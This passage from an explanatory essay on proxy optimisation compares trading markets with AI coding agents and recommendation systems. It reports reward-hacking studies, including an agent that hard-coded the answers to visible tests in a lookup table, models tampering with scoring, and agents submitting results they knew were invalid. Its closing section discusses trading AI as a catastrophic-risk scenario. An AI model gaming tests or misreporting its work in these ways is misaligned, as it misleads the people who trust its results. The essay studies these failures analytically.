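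Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current state. Fully optimising the proxy must then make things worse. The condition holds for a robot that starts at 3 and 3, with a total of 6, because the best total without any accuracy is 4.25. It fails for the robot in the table, which starts with a total of 4.

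Markets probably satisfy Actual Balance, since instant prices based on no research would surely be worse than today's. But the theorem describes the endpoint of optimisation, and trading may stop well before that. According to Grossman and Stiglitz, research becomes more profitable as other people give it up, which draws some traders back. Nothing similar leads the robot to restore accuracy. Traders abandon research completely only when the extra profit is too small to draw them back, as in the middle range of costs in Dugast and Foucault's model.

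The model also fits trading profit imperfectly. Its proxies include some of the things people value and omit others, whereas profit only tends to correlate with useful information. Neth calls a measure like profit a correlated proxy and shows that omitted attributes still end at their minimum, but whether that is harmful depends on how valuable those attributes are.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as conditions change. After the first step in the table, a small amount of resources would add four times as much accuracy as speed, so the owner should start rewarding accuracy. Repeating this keeps improving the total, provided the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can respond.

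Neth replies that someone who could measure every attribute well enough to do this would hardly need a proxy. A less demanding rule is to stop when outcomes get worse, but the decline may appear late or have other causes. A regulator who applied that rule to high-frequency trading would have had to wait years for company earnings, then separate the effect of fast trading from that of the financial crisis.

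### Writing code and shipping it

Automated coding is a good example of a measure rising much faster than the results people want. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared their output for 30 weeks.

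The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that edit code while the developer watches, and agents that work alone. The table shows output as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools:

| Output | Autocomplete only | All three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 1.1 | 2.5 |
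| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Commits may have risen partly because developers adopted tools at the start of a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two products that contain no AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the increase. The figure for releases is less certain. Among agents that work alongside the developer, Claude Code raised releases by 29%, while the estimates for the other two were close to zero.

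The researchers attribute the pattern to the work people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for that work. Their formula implies that even unlimited free code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59% if people did the same amount of work there.

The gains shrank further once the software reached users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, did not rise. The proportion of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also roughly flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions kept falling. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet, but the data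 cannot show which.

This is a bottleneck more than a Goodhart failure, because the study gives no evidence that developers produced useless code to score well on a measure. More code did lead to more releases. But a manager who pays for commits, or judges an AI tool by them, could mistake a 180% rise in activity for an equal rise in useful software. A regulator who judges a market by how quickly prices move could make a similar mistake.

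### Passing tests without doing the task

Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system raises its reward without doing the intended task. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, looked for it by giving coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data-reading tool to an entire operating system. The agents received written instructions and a set of visible tests, each checking one feature. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. The researchers measured

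gap = percentage of visible tests passed − percentage of hidden tests passed.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps were often large. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small tasks also produced large gaps.

One agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. It used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests, then stored them in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the agent's attempts selected the table because it scored higher on the visible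 tests.

Such deliberate cheating was rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between the two scores as reward hacking. This seems too broad, because combining features is also harder than building them one by one, so an agent can fail the hidden tests without cheating. Either way, anyone who trusted the visible score would have been equally misled.

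Making the visible tests more realistic helped on some tasks but not on others. Adding tests that combined features reduced the gap for the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased the gap for the compiler task by 25 points. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average. More attempts did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

Other benchmarks test for shortcuts more directly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks in which they could skip a check, infer the answer from nearby data or tamper with the scoring. The models did so in 0% to 13.9% of cases. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. This suggests that stronger pressure to maximize a reward leads to more shortcuts, but the comparison covers only one model family.

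Simple changes to the test environment cut the average rate of shortcuts from about 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks. But models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks took them more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses shortcuts only when the models can find an honest solution.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) reports a far higher rate, with reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents on artificial machine-learning tasks that contained planted shortcuts. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. The experiment shows that many agents will take a shortcut when one is available, but it does not measure how often shortcuts occur in ordinary work.

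The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against combining such figures into a single rate. Exploiting visible tests, tampering with the scoring and neglecting unmeasured qualities are different failures with different remedies. The survey recommends reporting how much of the scoring code the model could see and whether the behaviour continues after someone closes the loophole.

### Which lessons carry over from trading

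Coding agents, much like trading algorithms, are rewarded before anyone knows how good their decisions were. Tests give a score within minutes, while a fault may appear only when a customer uses the program. Content recommendation has the same problem. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a site's goals are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, but well-being is extremely hard to measure. The example represents limited resources by requiring the squares of the four scores to add up to at most 100, so an even split gives each a score of 5 and a total of 20. If the site rewards only revenue and engagement, each rises to about 7.1, but the total falls to 14.1 if the other two drop to zero.

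Rewarding only the first to respond is much less common in other automated systems. The agents in *SpecBench* had at least ten minutes for each step and scored no extra points for finishing early. They took shortcuts because the tests accepted them, so slowing every agent down would not have helped. HFTBench does reward language models for speed, but only because it imitates a trading race. Batch auctions and speed bumps are therefore poor models for fixing most other automated systems.

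Whether quick answers reduce the pay for careful ones depends on where the two compete. The genuine compiler lost to the lookup table because the search program kept whichever version scored higher. This resembles displacement, but the table won by exploiting the tests, and no market price was involved. Online marketplaces provide closer examples of displacement. Demirer and colleagues cite work showing that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell, and that AI-made pictures displaced existing suppliers on a stock-image site. Their own app data do not show whether careful developers now earn less, so it is too early to say whether the same is happening in software.

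Later feedback can correct errors in all these systems, but developers can get it sooner than traders. A developer can write hidden tests and run them today, while nobody can look up what a company will earn in five years. RavenPack's subscribers seem to have learned which scores to trust because they could check thousands of them against later prices, and hidden tests can provide a similar record. But if a developer keeps choosing whichever program does best on the hidden tests, those tests become part of the reward, and the developer needs new ones to find out whether the program works.

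### Trading programs as an AI risk

Some contributors to AI safety forums treat algorithmic trading as a central example of AI risk. They consider it more realistic than the best-known example, an AI that turns the world into paperclips because its goal includes nothing else. Trading stood out when they looked for uses of AI that would attract the most advanced systems and were especially prone to failure. Trading systems make decisions in milliseconds, which leaves no time for a person to check them. A trading firm that leads in AI might also find further research profitable at every stage until a catastrophe, even if it ignored safety.

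Large models may be too slow for high-frequency trading, as the response times in HFTBench suggest. But a forum reply to this objection points out that a slow model could design and adjust a simple, fast program in the background. This reply is fairly convincing now that coding agents can write large programs.

Slower trading leaves models more time for computation, but they would compete with people who are already among the best at forecasting, so easy profits may be scarce. A sufficiently capable system might make more money by starting a company than by trading shares. Another critic doubts that any trading system could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, arguing that the system would have to be almost all-knowing and its developers badly wrong about what they had built.

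Trading's record so far supports a more modest worry. Its worst incidents wiped out a great deal of value on paper, but most of it came back within minutes or days. Firms also have good reason to control their programs, since a faulty one can cause them huge losses. The preset limits that halted many programs during the 2010 crash protected the firms, but they also removed buyers from a falling market.
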